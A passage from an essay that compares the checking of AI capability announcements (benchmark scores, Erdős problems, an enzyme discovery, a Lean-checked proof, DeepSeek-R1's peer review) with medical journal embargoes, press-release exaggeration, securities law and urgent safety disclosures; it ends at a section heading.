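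The ARC Prize Foundation's tests suggest that the change of model mattered a great deal. In December the foundation scored o3 at 75.7 percent on its first puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, and at 87.5 percent with far more computing power. When it tested the released model at its medium setting in April, the score was 53 percent. The December results were accurate, but they were for a model that customers never received. An embargo that required only an outside test would have let OpenAI announce the same figures on the same day. To protect buyers, the checker would have to test the version on sale and state how much computing power the test used.

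A further problem with the FrontierMath score was OpenAI's relationship with the benchmark's maker, Epoch AI. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that OpenAI's contract had kept Epoch AI from disclosing the company's funding until the day of the o3 announcement. A contractor complained that mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and acknowledged that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch AI had held back for independent tests. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems or solutions.

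None of this shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. But people who watched the livestream did not know that the company had seen the questions, so they could not weigh the risk. A developer under an embargo would also want to choose its own checker, and might well pay it. Readers would need to know about the payment and any access to the answers.

The scores are now out of date. OpenAI reported about 40 percent on FrontierMath for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and during 2026 its internal models solved problems that no mathematician had solved.

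### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Even a correct score on the right version of a model can mislead. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a later ARC Prize benchmark in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments by trial and error. ARC Prize verified the result. But Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the benchmark's standard setup, according to another ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

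The setup is the software that presents each environment to the model and passes on its moves. OpenAI's score of 100 percent came from a setup adapted for its own models. This is legitimate, since a customer would also want to run a model with the software that suits it best, but the score isn't comparable with scores from the standard setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, almost nine points more than Astra.

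Both of Astra's scores show huge progress. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 percent, while people could solve every environment. ARC Prize's check changed what a reader could conclude about Astra's lead over its competitors, but not about this progress. A rule that developers must publish the standard score next to the adapted one would have the same effect without further delay.

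### The Erdős problems

Announcements of discoveries are harder to check than scores, partly because the developer is claiming that nobody had found the result before. OpenAI staff wrongly made this claim in October 2025 about some of the more than one thousand problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists the problems and their status. When he marks one as open, he means that he doesn't know of a solution.

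OpenAI researchers had been using GPT-5 to search the literature for solutions that Bloom had missed. Sébastien Bubeck's first post made clear that the model had "solved" one problem by finding that someone had already solved it 20 years earlier. His colleague Mark Sellke then reported that thousands of further queries had turned up solutions to ten problems listed as open and partial progress on 11 more. When Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, shared this result, he wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems.

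Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, which Bloom had not known about. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied, "this is embarrassing." Weil deleted the post. Bubeck, who had also promoted the results, acknowledged that "only solutions in the literature were found", but defended the work, arguing that searching the literature is hard. TechCrunch covered the exchange in *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (2025).

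Bubeck had a point, since the search found papers that Bloom, the site's editor, had missed. But the public had heard a much bigger claim. Checking with Bloom by email would probably have prevented the mistake and taken perhaps a day.

Checking the mathematics would not have caught Weil's error, because the solutions were correct and he was wrong about who had found them. AI systems have since solved open Erdős problems themselves, so a similar post today could well be true, but someone would still have to check whether an older paper contains the answer.

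### Anthropic's enzyme system

A dispute over a biological finding in September 2026 showed how difficult that question can be. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presented the first result from a laboratory team the company had formed that spring. According to the announcement, Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

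The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. The accompanying technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search through 1.9 billion protein clusters. About 950 Claude agents worked on the search for 21 hours. They identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

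One candidate came from jumbo phages, very large viruses that infect bacteria. Its enzyme gene comes with a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. Anthropic named the family ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, and compared the pattern to CRISPR, the bacterial repeats that led to gene editing.

Anthropic did get an outside opinion from Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing. He reviewed the report and called the finding "genuinely intriguing" in a comment that the company included in its announcement.

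Within days, a University of Copenhagen computational biologist, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, said that his own group had already spent four years working on these enzymes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), which draws on a New York Times story, reports that the researchers had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons" but had not published their findings. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems."

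Mestre had also used Claude heavily in his research. In an interview carried by Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), he said Claude had access to parts of his team's Google Drive and Slack messages. He said the overlap included the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar proteins. He suspected that Claude had drawn on his unpublished work, much as Buckmaster did in the Navier–Stokes dispute, but could not say whether it had.

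Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". It also said that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Bot Mutiny found no evidence that settles the question. Two groups searching for odd reverse transcriptases could have found the same ones independently.

The word "autonomously" is easier to judge. The technical report, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, describes a search that ran "without human intervention", followed by a phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". Mestre pointed out that people had set Claude a narrow problem and that experts had already computed the data set. He would call the work AI-assisted even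 if Claude had reached the result without help from his files.

Biologists also objected to the word "discovered". Yoon and colleagues had not shown that the enzyme was active, and they did not know what the system does for the virus. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery comes from working out what the cluster does. The chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

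Peer review might have fixed part of this. A careful reviewer would probably have asked Anthropic to qualify "autonomously", since its own technical report already did. If Shipman is right, a specialist in these enzymes could also have warned the company that others knew of them. But a reviewer could not have found Mestre's results in the literature. Waiting until the function was clear could have taken much longer. Biologists first noticed CRISPR repeats in 1987 and took 20 years to show experimentally that the repeats belong to a bacterial immune system.

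Anthropic had made an earlier biological claim that outsiders could test directly. Its *Claude accelerates protein design* described how Claude designed minibinders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, as many medicines do. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs, a step that still takes weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Such tests show whether a protein binds to its target, so an embargo on this kind of claim would naturally end when the results came in.

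### A disproof that a computer can check

In mathematics the wait can be much shorter. In six papers dated December 4, 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The conjecture stated that if a smooth four-dimensional space matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously, it must also match it smoothly. The papers construct "exotic" spheres that match it continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that the main result is proved in Lean.

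Lean checks every step, so a topologist can confirm the result without following the whole argument. They only need to run the checker and read the definitions and final statement to make sure these express the conjecture, which they can do in hours or days.

By contrast, Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the original Poincaré conjecture, about three-dimensional spheres, in 2002 and 2003 without a computer-checked version. Other mathematicians did not publish complete accounts of it until 2006, and they confirmed that he was right. An embargo until then would have kept a correct result from the public for about three years.

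There was also no risk of repeating the Erdős mistake, because any topologist would have known if someone had already settled such a famous question. The remaining questions are ones Lean can't decide, such as how much the construction owes to earlier work and what else mathematicians can do with it. Mathematicians can study these questions only once they have the papers, so an embargo would postpone most of the useful scrutiny. For a theorem with a computer-checked proof, a delay of more than a few days would do almost nothing to reduce hype.

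### DeepSeek-R1 under peer review

Developers rarely submit papers on major language models to journals. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did so for R1, a model trained to reason through problems before answering. It released R1 and a preprint in January 2025 and sent the paper to *Nature* in February. *Nature* accepted it in July, and Daya Guo and colleagues published the final version on September 17 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

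Eight specialists reviewed the paper, and *Nature* described some of their requests in an editorial, *Bring us your LLMs* (2025). One concern was that benchmark questions might have been in R1's training data, which would inflate its scores. The authors explained how they had tried to prevent this and added results on tests published after the model's release. Reviewers also found too little information about safety, so the authors added a section on how they had tested R1's safety and how it compared with rival models.

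The authors also made smaller changes, toning down language that made the model sound human and adding detail about its training data. They told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although its base model had trained on web pages that may have contained AI-generated text.

DeepSeek's central claim was that a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for correct answers, without people first showing it worked examples. As with most of the medical preprints, review left the conclusion in place and improved the evidence for it. The added safety section was arguably the most valuable change, but it reached readers eight months after the public had started using the model.

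DeepSeek updated R1 in May and replaced it with a newer model, V3.1, in August, about four weeks before the reviewed paper came out. If DeepSeek had withheld R1's results until *Nature* published them, it would have been announcing the abilities of a model it had already replaced.

DeepSeek let anyone download R1 from the first day, so researchers could run their own tests without waiting for the journal. The journal's reviewers contributed by getting the company to disclose information that nobody could learn by running the model, such as how DeepSeek had screened its training data.

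### How long each check takes

The durations in this table are for checkers who already have access to the model, the proof or the designs. They are rough estimates where the cases give no exact figure.

| Capability claim | Check it needs | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a public benchmark | An outsider repeats the test on the version customers will use | Hours to days |
| Score on a private benchmark | The owner uses questions the developer has not seen, and discloses the setup and any funding | Days |
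| Theorem with a computer-checked proof | A specialist runs the checker and reads the formal statement | Hours to days |
| Theorem with an ordinary written proof | Specialists work through the argument | Weeks to years |
| Solution to a problem listed as open | Specialists search for earlier solutions | Days, though they may miss unpublished work |
| Protein designed to bind to a target | An outside laboratory makes and tests it | Weeks |
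| Newly found biological system | Laboratories establish what it does | Months to decades |
| Account of how a developer built a model | Journal reviewers question the authors and request missing data | Five months to acceptance and seven to publication, for DeepSeek-R1 |

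## What a press embargo does to news coverage and to markets

Outside checkers may need hours or years to test a capability result, and everyone who knows about it has to keep quiet until they finish. Medical journals use press embargoes to extend the silence beyond peer review. An AI developer under a capability embargo could also extend the silence after the check and brief reporters during that time. In medicine, embargoes have given reporters time to work, but they haven't kept exaggeration out of the news, and some investors have seen embargoed results before patients did.

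### How an embargo works

A journal chooses which forthcoming papers to promote and sends reporters advance copies, usually with press releases and the authors' contact details. Physics World's *Mind the hack* reported that *Science* emailed about 5,400 journalists weekly, just under a week before publication. The reporters then interview the authors and ask other specialists for their opinions. Three to five days is a reasonable time for this, according to the Council of Science Editors' *Responsibilities to the Media*.

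News outlets publish their stories simultaneously when an embargo lifts, which gives science news a weekly timetable. *How the FDA Manipulates the Media*, a 2016 *Scientific American* investigation, described stories from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* appearing on Monday, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) on Tuesday, *Nature* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* on Wednesday, and *Science* on Thursday.

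A newspaper that publishes before an embargo ends can lose access to the journal. In July 2002, a few hours before an embargo ended, the Detroit Free Press reported that researchers had stopped a large study of hormone replacement therapy. JAMA, which was about to publish the study, cut off the newspaper's access and demanded an apology from the reporter, Patricia Anstett. She said she had confirmed the story before she received JAMA's press release. According to *News You Can't Use* (Wenner, 2002), the study's doctors had asked the newspaper to wait, partly because the volunteers were about to receive letters telling them to stop taking the hormones.

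Editors don't always impose the penalty. In 1994 the television network ABC reported a day early that beta carotene might increase the risk of cancer. The New England Journal kept sending ABC its copies because, as Wehrwein reports, the network had expressed regret.

### Arguments over the embargo

Reporters asked for embargoes and began using them in the 1920s, though scientists needed persuading. Embargoes gave reporters time to understand a story without being beaten to it. Wenner found that many still valued the extra time and the equal chance embargoes gave small news organisations. JAMA's editor, Catherine DeAngelis, told her that if journals dropped the embargo, "about 1,000 reporters would be screaming their heads off".

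Embargoes don't always give reporters equal access. In January 2016 the California Institute of Technology had evidence of a ninth planet in the outer solar system and gave only a dozen reporters early access to the study and its authors. Pallab Ghosh of the BBC complained that everyone else on a news deadline had no time to digest the paper or find independent views.

In *Embargoed Science* (2006), the science journalist Vincent Kiernan draws on a survey of 25 daily US newspapers and interviews with reporters to argue that embargoes encourage pack journalism. In a WNYC Studios radio interview, also titled *Embargoed Science*, he said that reporters follow perhaps 30 or 40 journals out of thousands, and that these are the ones with embargoes. Good research in other journals, such as those in geophysics, gets little attention.

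A separate count of newspaper stories supports part of this argument. *Press Releases of Science Journal Articles* (de Semir, 1998) examined 1,060 stories, of which 142 referred to journal articles. Of those 142, 84 percent referred to an article that a press release had mentioned. Articles near the top of a press release also appeared in more newspapers than those further down. Journals presumably put their most newsworthy papers first, so press releases may not explain the whole pattern.

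In an essay for the American Physical Society, Kiernan argued that a steady supply of embargoed papers leaves reporters little time to investigate fraud, failed research or the mistreatment of research subjects. It also makes each week's paper look like a breakthrough, while later studies that play down the finding get much less coverage. Parthasarathy reports that when *PLoS Biology* published a paper on the songs of male mice, readers downloaded it more than 40,000 times in a week, and that even the lead author thought it got too much attention.

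Kiernan doubted that the extra time makes stories more accurate. He pointed out that reporters cover Supreme Court decisions and plane crashes without an embargo, and said that mistakes caused by a reporter's usual working habits would probably happen whether the reporter had a day or a week. He argued by analogy and did not compare error rates. He proposed letting authors and reporters speak as soon as peer review is complete.

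Ivan Oransky, who founded the blog Embargo Watch and used to run the health news service Reuters Health, blames reporters as well as journals. Improbable Research's *A blockade on embargoes, to loose the flood of hidden science news?* (2016) quotes him arguing that reporters feel they must publish the minute a study comes out and make every finding sound important. He holds embargoes largely responsible for coverage in which coffee is good for people one week and bad the next.

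Oransky (2011), in *Embargoes*, also described how an embargo can feed hype. In late 2010 NASA announced a news conference about a finding that "will impact the search for evidence of extraterrestrial life". Wild speculation followed while *Science* held the paper, which was about bacteria that supposedly used arsenic, under embargo. Oransky argued that keeping an embargo in place at such times stops reporters from correcting misinformation. He also questioned whether embargoes of less than an hour, which one medical journal had used, could help anyone write a more accurate story.

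An AI developer can create a news event without an embargo, as OpenAI did with its o3 livestream. Giving reporters the FrontierMath score a few days early might still have helped. They could have asked Epoch AI who paid for the benchmark and how much computing power the test used, provided Epoch AI was free to answer.

### Exaggeration after peer review

Reporters often rely on press releases, which usually reach them without outside review. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) measured how far such releases go beyond the papers they promote. The study covered 462 releases on health-related research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the peer-reviewed papers and 668 news stories.

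They looked for three kinds of exaggeration. A release might give readers more direct advice than the paper did. It might turn a correlation into a cause, for example by claiming that wine raises the risk of cancer when the study had shown only that people who drink more wine get cancer more often. Or it might apply a result from animals or cells to people. Each percentage for releases below covers only the releases where that kind of exaggeration was possible, which numbered between 105 and 213 depending on the kind.

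| Exaggeration | Releases that contained it | Stories that contained it after an exaggerated release | Stories that contained it after a release without it | All stories that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% | 36% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 39% |
| Animal or cell result applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 47% |

If the press releases caused the whole difference, accurate ones would roughly halve the first two kinds of exaggeration in the news and remove almost four-fifths of the third. The study can't prove that they did, because press officers and reporters may independently overstate some findings in the same way. But reporters rely so heavily on press releases that copying is the most likely explanation for much of the exaggeration.

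The universities may also have gained little from exaggerating. In each category, exaggerated press releases were about seven percentage points more likely to get at least one news story, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The samples were too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

The papers had already passed peer review, so in these cases the overstatement came afterwards. Scientists usually approve university press releases, so Sumner and colleagues held the authors mainly responsible. Checked AI results can be overstated in the same way. Kevin Weil's post about the Erdős problems and Anthropic's announcement of its enzyme system both claimed more than the underlying work showed. An outside checker who approved only the proofs or the technical report would not have corrected either announcement. A capability embargo should therefore require the checker to read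 the announcement too.

Changing the wording of a release seems to help somewhat. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with nine UK press offices and 312 releases. For some releases, the researchers suggested headlines and main claims that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" instead of "increases" for a correlation. For others, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. Some releases got both suggestions, and a control group got only an irrelevant synonym change. Press officers could accept or refuse the changes.

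The randomised comparison showed a small effect. Headlines matched the evidence in 56 percent of news stories when the researchers had tried to correct the release, and in 52 percent otherwise. They found no significant improvement in the stories' main claims. One reason is that many releases in the control group were already cautious. Press officers also refused 24 of the 59 suggested changes to main claims.

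When Adams and colleagues compared stories by what the releases finally contained, the gap was much larger, at 60 percent versus 32 percent. That comparison was not randomized, so press officers who chose careful wording may differ from the others in other ways. The trial also found no loss of publicity, as 55 percent of releases attracted news coverage whether or not the researchers had tried to correct the claims.

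Adams and colleagues found that press releases had become more cautious than in the two years before the trial. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, likewise reported that causal overstatement fell after researchers had drawn attention to it. Someone could publish the same kind of comparison for AI, checking each developer's announcements against its own technical reports, without an embargo or delay. However, university press offices may be easier to persuade than an AI company that is trying to sell a product.

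### What a newspaper strike revealed

Publicity also affects which papers scientists read. David Phillips, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, compared New England Journal papers that the New York Times covered in 1979 with papers of the same type from the same issues that it did not cover. In the first year after publication, the covered papers received 73 percent more citations from other researchers. They remained ahead in each of the ten years he examined.

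Phillips used a strike at the Times to test whether its coverage drew researchers to papers or the newspaper simply chose better ones. During the strike, which lasted from August to November 1978, the Times produced a reduced edition for the record but sold no copies to the public. If its editors had merely been picking important research, the papers they chose during the strike should also have attracted extra citations. Phillips concluded that they had not, and that the coverage itself was drawing researchers to the papers.

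The strike lasted only about three months and so covered few papers, which makes the conclusion less secure than the 73 percent figure. UCSD (1991) announced the study in a press release embargoed until 6 p.m. the day before publication.

The result weakens the idea that only the public needs journals to protect it from hype. If a newspaper story can influence what medical researchers cite for a decade, a dramatic AI announcement can probably influence what AI researchers work on, and a later correction might not undo that influence.

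### Embargoes that forbid outside comment

Some organisations give reporters early access to news only if they agree not to ask outsiders about it. Journalists call this a close-hold embargo. It removes the main benefit of an ordinary embargo, because reporters can't use the extra time to check the claim.

In January 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offered reporters an early look at new rules for medical devices if they agreed not to consult outsiders before the embargo lifted. Oransky wrote that without independent sources, "journalists become stenographers". The Association of Health Care Journalists objected, and that June the agency adopted a policy that let reporters consult outsiders who agreed to respect the embargo.

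The FDA later broke its own policy. Scientific American used freedom-of-information requests to obtain documents about two briefings in 2014. At the first, in February, the FDA briefed ten reporters on a public health advertising campaign. An internal plan described the briefing as "an opportunity to shape the news stories". The next day, almost none of the coverage included independent comment.

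The second briefing, on April 23, covered proposed rules for electronic cigarettes. Within hours, officials heard that a reporter was trying to speak to a member of Congress, and they threatened to bar from future briefings anyone who broke the terms. The public learned of the restriction because the New York Times mentioned it in its story. An FDA official then complained to the Times reporter about the "swipe" at the embargo.

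One argument for the restriction is that FDA decisions can move share prices, so officials want as few people as possible to know in advance. According to Physics Today's *Critics condemn restrictions forced on science media*, the columnist Megan McArdle accepts this point but worries that the agency would use its control to avoid unwelcome stories. In January 2017 the FDA's departing media chief said the agency had banned close-hold embargoes and committed to this in writing, according to the National Association of Science Writers' *Is this hated embargo practice ending?* (2017). The FDA had broken an earlier written policy in 2014.

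Scientists have also limited whom reporters can consult about embargoed research. In 2014 the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics told about a dozen reporters that researchers had detected traces of gravitational waves from the early universe. The reporters could speak only to scientists who had already seen the papers. The signal turned out to come from cosmic dust. Experimentalists were more likely to spot that flaw, but the center's list of approved scientists included only theorists and no experimentalists.

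There is little evidence of close-hold terms at AI launch briefings. Technology companies have long used ordinary embargoes, and in 2008 the website TechCrunch grew so tired of them that it announced, "From this point on we will break every embargo we agree to," as quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *The Upshot of Embargoes*. The nearest documented AI case is the contract that barred Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath. It restricted an outside expert rather than a reporter, but a reporter who called Epoch AI before the o3 announcement could not have learned who had funded the benchmark.

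The lack of other known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because reporters who accept such terms seldom mention them. Several reporters who had probably attended the FDA briefings later refused to discuss them. Any press briefing under a capability embargo should let reporters consult experts they choose, including people the developer would prefer they not call.

### The aspirin trial

On December 18, 1987, researchers cut short a trial of aspirin in 22,000 doctors because the data had convinced them that aspirin prevented heart attacks. The New England Journal embargoed the results until 6 p.m. on Wednesday, January 27, 1988. Reuters published the story about 36 hours early. Reuters said that a business reporter in Washington had learned of the result independently and did not know about the embargo. Newspapers then saw no reason to hold the story.

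After Relman suspended Reuters for six months, Reuters announced that it would no longer respect the Journal's embargo dates, since the suspension had ended its agreement to do so. "We don't have an agreement, do we?" its North American executive editor told the Los Angeles Times (*Reuters Challenges Medical Periodical’s Rules on News Stories*).

I. Herbert Scheinberg, a professor of medicine and one of the doctors in the trial, argued that the public should have heard sooner because people with heart disease might have benefited from starting aspirin six weeks earlier. Relman called this "simply nonsense" and said it would have been irresponsible to release the findings before other experts had examined them.

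The press embargo caused only about two days of the 40-day delay between the end of the trial and publication, since reporters received their copies on Mondays, according to Time's *A Journal's Headache*. Review and production took up the rest, while the researchers kept quiet. Scheinberg accused them of doing so at the Journal's request. Relman's argument justifies waiting for reviewers, but not the last two days, when the review was over and reporters already had the paper.

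### Trading on results before publication

Investors also want early access to medical results. After the hormone study ended in 2002, the Chicago Board Options Exchange reviewed "unusual trading" in shares of Wyeth, which made the drug. Many people had known about the result before the public did, though a review doesn't establish that anyone broke the law.

Weeks before its annual meeting, the American Society of Clinical Oncology sent summaries of forthcoming studies to its 19,000 members, and some reached Wall Street. The society's embargo barred journalists from reporting on the summaries, even if they had obtained them from someone else, so traders could act on information that newspapers couldn't print. Scott Gottlieb, a doctor and critic of such embargoes, wrote that the affected stocks began to rise more than two weeks before the meeting.

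The society's chief executive, Charles Balch, defended the policy as protection against preliminary conclusions that later studies might contradict. The society also made readers click through a confidentiality agreement before opening the summaries. Balch admitted to Wenner that the society was still looking for a solution.

On May 3, 2007, Steven Haffner, a reviewer for the Journal, leaked a paper about the diabetes drug rosiglitazone by faxing the manuscript to a friend at GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which sold the drug as Avandia. In the paper, Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, and his co-author Wolski combined earlier trials and found a 43 percent higher risk of heart attack among people who took the drug, although the absolute difference in the number of heart attacks was small. GSK had paid Haffner about $75,000 in consulting and speaking fees since 1999, according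 to a letter from Senator Charles Grassley of the Senate Finance Committee (2008).

A GSK spokeswoman said that Haffner had wanted technical advice and that the company had decided it would be inappropriate to respond. But *Rosiglitazone, marketing, and medical science* (2010), an article in the BMJ, reports that GSK circulated the manuscript widely among its staff. A company statistician looked for weaknesses and wrote on May 4 that there was "no statistical reason for disregarding the findings as presented". On May 8 GSK's head of research noted that the company and the FDA had reached similar conclusions from their own data.

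The Journal published the paper on May 21, and GSK's shares fell by nearly 8 percent that day. The company had known about the findings for 18 days, while its patients and most of its shareholders had not. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Reviewer leaked data to Glaxo* (2008), its spokeswoman said that no senior executive had profited by selling shares in that time, but added, "I haven't analyzed the entire company." Haffner told *Nature* that his reason for sending the fax was "a mystery" and that he had shown bad judgment.

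The Journal banned the cardiologist Martin Leon from reviewing for five years because he had disclosed a paper's findings at a conference, but the ban couldn't undo the disclosure. An AI developer can often see an external evaluator's criticism before the public does, without a leak.

### Securities law and held AI results

If a capability embargo made AI developers hold valuable results for longer, more employees, checkers and reporters would have a chance to trade on them. US securities law already restricts this when the information is material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. To decide whether an uncertain event is material, courts follow the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in Basic v. Levinson and weigh both how likely the event is and how much it would matter.

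If a result would raise a developer's value by 20 percent once outsiders confirmed it, and there is a 50 percent chance that they will, the expected effect is a 10 percent increase. The law sets no fixed percentage for materiality, but such a result could well be material before outsiders finish checking it. A slightly better benchmark score probably would not be material.

A company may usually stay silent about a material result. In the Basic decision, the Supreme Court wrote that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose. But a developer that bought back shares from its employees while hiding a result that would raise the shares' price could be committing fraud, even if the shares don't trade on an exchange. Checkers and reporters who had promised confidentiality could also break the law by trading. In 1987 the Court upheld the conviction of R. Foster Winans,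 a Wall Street Journal columnist who had told stockbrokers what his columns would say before the newspaper printed them.

Publicly traded companies, such as Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, must also follow Regulation FD. If they give material information to analysts or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, they must make it public unless the recipients agree to keep it confidential. Developers could therefore share results with outside checkers under a confidentiality agreement.

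A company would find it harder to keep a result secret after a rumour. Nasdaq, where both companies list their shares, generally requires prompt disclosure of material information but allows some delay while a company can keep the information confidential. A rumour like the one that prompted OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes could force a listed company to announce a result before the checkers had finished.

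A private developer has more freedom to show an unchecked result to investors in confidence. A capability embargo that covered only public announcements would leave those investors exposed to hype, although they could sue if the developer knowingly misled them.

The rules are stricter when a company prepares to sell shares to the public for the first time. It may not offer them before it files a registration statement, the document that describes the business to investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can treat publicity that raises interest in the shares as an illegal offer. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company went public, and Google added the text to its registration statement. Companies may still give customers the kind of factual information they regularly release, so an AI developer could probably continue to publish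 routine benchmark scores, but a sudden announcement about the future of its technology would be riskier.

A capability embargo could conflict with a developer's registration statement. If the statement omits or misstates a material fact, investors can sue the company even if the mistake was honest. A developer with a material but unchecked result might have to postpone the offering or disclose the result and say that checking is incomplete. An embargo would need an exception for that disclosure. The threat of a lawsuit also gives a developer a reason to avoid hype during an offering, and investors have more power to punish hype than a journal does.

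Investors can also sue over bad news that a company withheld. In 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data. Alphabet told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. A newspaper reported the flaw that October, and in 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to pursue part of a fraud case over the quarterly reports. An AI developer that withheld a serious safety finding while assuring investors that its risks were unchanged could face a similar claim.

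## How medicine releases urgent safety findings before publication

Ingelfinger's 1969 rule made no exception for findings that patients needed urgently, so it could keep authors quiet about a dangerous drug as well as a promising one. The New England Journal of Medicine's editors published an exemption for urgent findings in 1991, and other medical journals now have similar ones. An embargo on AI capability results would need an equivalent exemption for urgent safety findings.

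### The 1991 editorial

The US government had paid for the aspirin trial, but the public learned the result on a private journal's schedule. This alarmed critics, and the NIH later held a conference on embargoes and journals' control over the release of research. *Time* headlined its story about the conference "Delays That Can Cause Death". According to Wehrwein, Relman told the conference that the Journal would not object if the government reviewed a study and decided to release it early.

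Jerome Kassirer succeeded Relman in 1991. Later that year, he and fellow editor Marcia Angell put the concession in writing, promising in an editorial to defer to officials at the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who thought early disclosure necessary "because of immediate implications for the public health".

Bioethics Today lists four exceptions to the Journal's rule:

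- Researchers may present posters and abstracts at scientific meetings.
- They may disclose findings in testimony to government committees.
- Public health authorities may release research they conducted or oversaw, even before anyone submits it for peer review, if they judge that it addresses an urgent public health issue.
- Authors of other urgent research may release it by special arrangement with the Journal.

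The first two exceptions apply even to trivial findings. The other two depend on urgency, which the author does not judge alone. That restriction makes sense, because researchers with a dramatic result tend to think it urgent. In 1985, for example, three French scientists held a press conference to announce that the drug cyclosporine was an effective treatment for AIDS. They never published evidence for the claim, and other researchers soon discredited it.

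### Clinical alerts

The NIH also issues clinical alerts to reach doctors before a journal does. NIH's *Clinical Alerts and Advisories* describes them as infrequent notices that speed up the release of findings from NIH-funded trials when those findings could significantly affect illness and death. The National Library of Medicine began putting them online in January 1991. In October 2011, for instance, the NIH warned that a common three-drug treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, was harmful. It stopped giving trial participants that combination but continued to test two other treatments.

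Officials can send such notices quickly. Around 1990, a monitoring board stopped a trial in AIDS patients who had recovered from a fungal form of meningitis. Fluconazole pills had worked as well as the standard intravenous drug at preventing relapses and were less toxic. The NIH's infectious disease institute immediately wrote to about 18,000 doctors and issued a press release a week later. This gave doctors some time to read about the result before patients asked about it, one of the benefits Relman claimed for the Ingelfinger Rule.

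Doctors act on alerts sent out before publication. The NIH sent out such alerts about two trials of carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a blocked artery in the neck. In *Clinical alerts have an immediate effect on medical practice*, Toma describes how Cary Gross and colleagues at Yale then studied the monthly rate of the operation in seven US states. They concluded that early release could change medical practice promptly and significantly. Doctors would presumably respond just as quickly to an alert that later turned out to be wrong.

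### The present rules

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes recommendations that many medical journals follow. ICMJE's *Overlapping Publications* has separate provisions for emergencies and ordinary times.

In a public health emergency, authors should release information with immediate implications for public health without worrying that a journal will then refuse it. Public health officials decide what counts as an emergency. The committee also encourages editors to give priority to authors who have made crucial data public without delay, whereas under the Ingelfinger rule, releasing findings early put publication at risk.

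The emergency provision was largely a response to the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2013, when researchers were slow to share data. In September 2015, health officials and researchers agreed that they should share results openly in emergencies. The ICMJE then confirmed that early release would not count against authors, and several leading journals repeated the promise during the COVID-19 pandemic.

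According to ICMJE, many journals forbid authors to share the findings of an accepted paper with the media, government agencies or manufacturers before publication. It says early reporting may be justified for major advances in treatment, reportable diseases and public health hazards, such as serious side effects of a drug. The author should get the editor's agreement in advance "when possible". An earlier version of the recommendations did not include those words, so it gave less protection to an author who could not reach the editor.

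### The fen-phen warning

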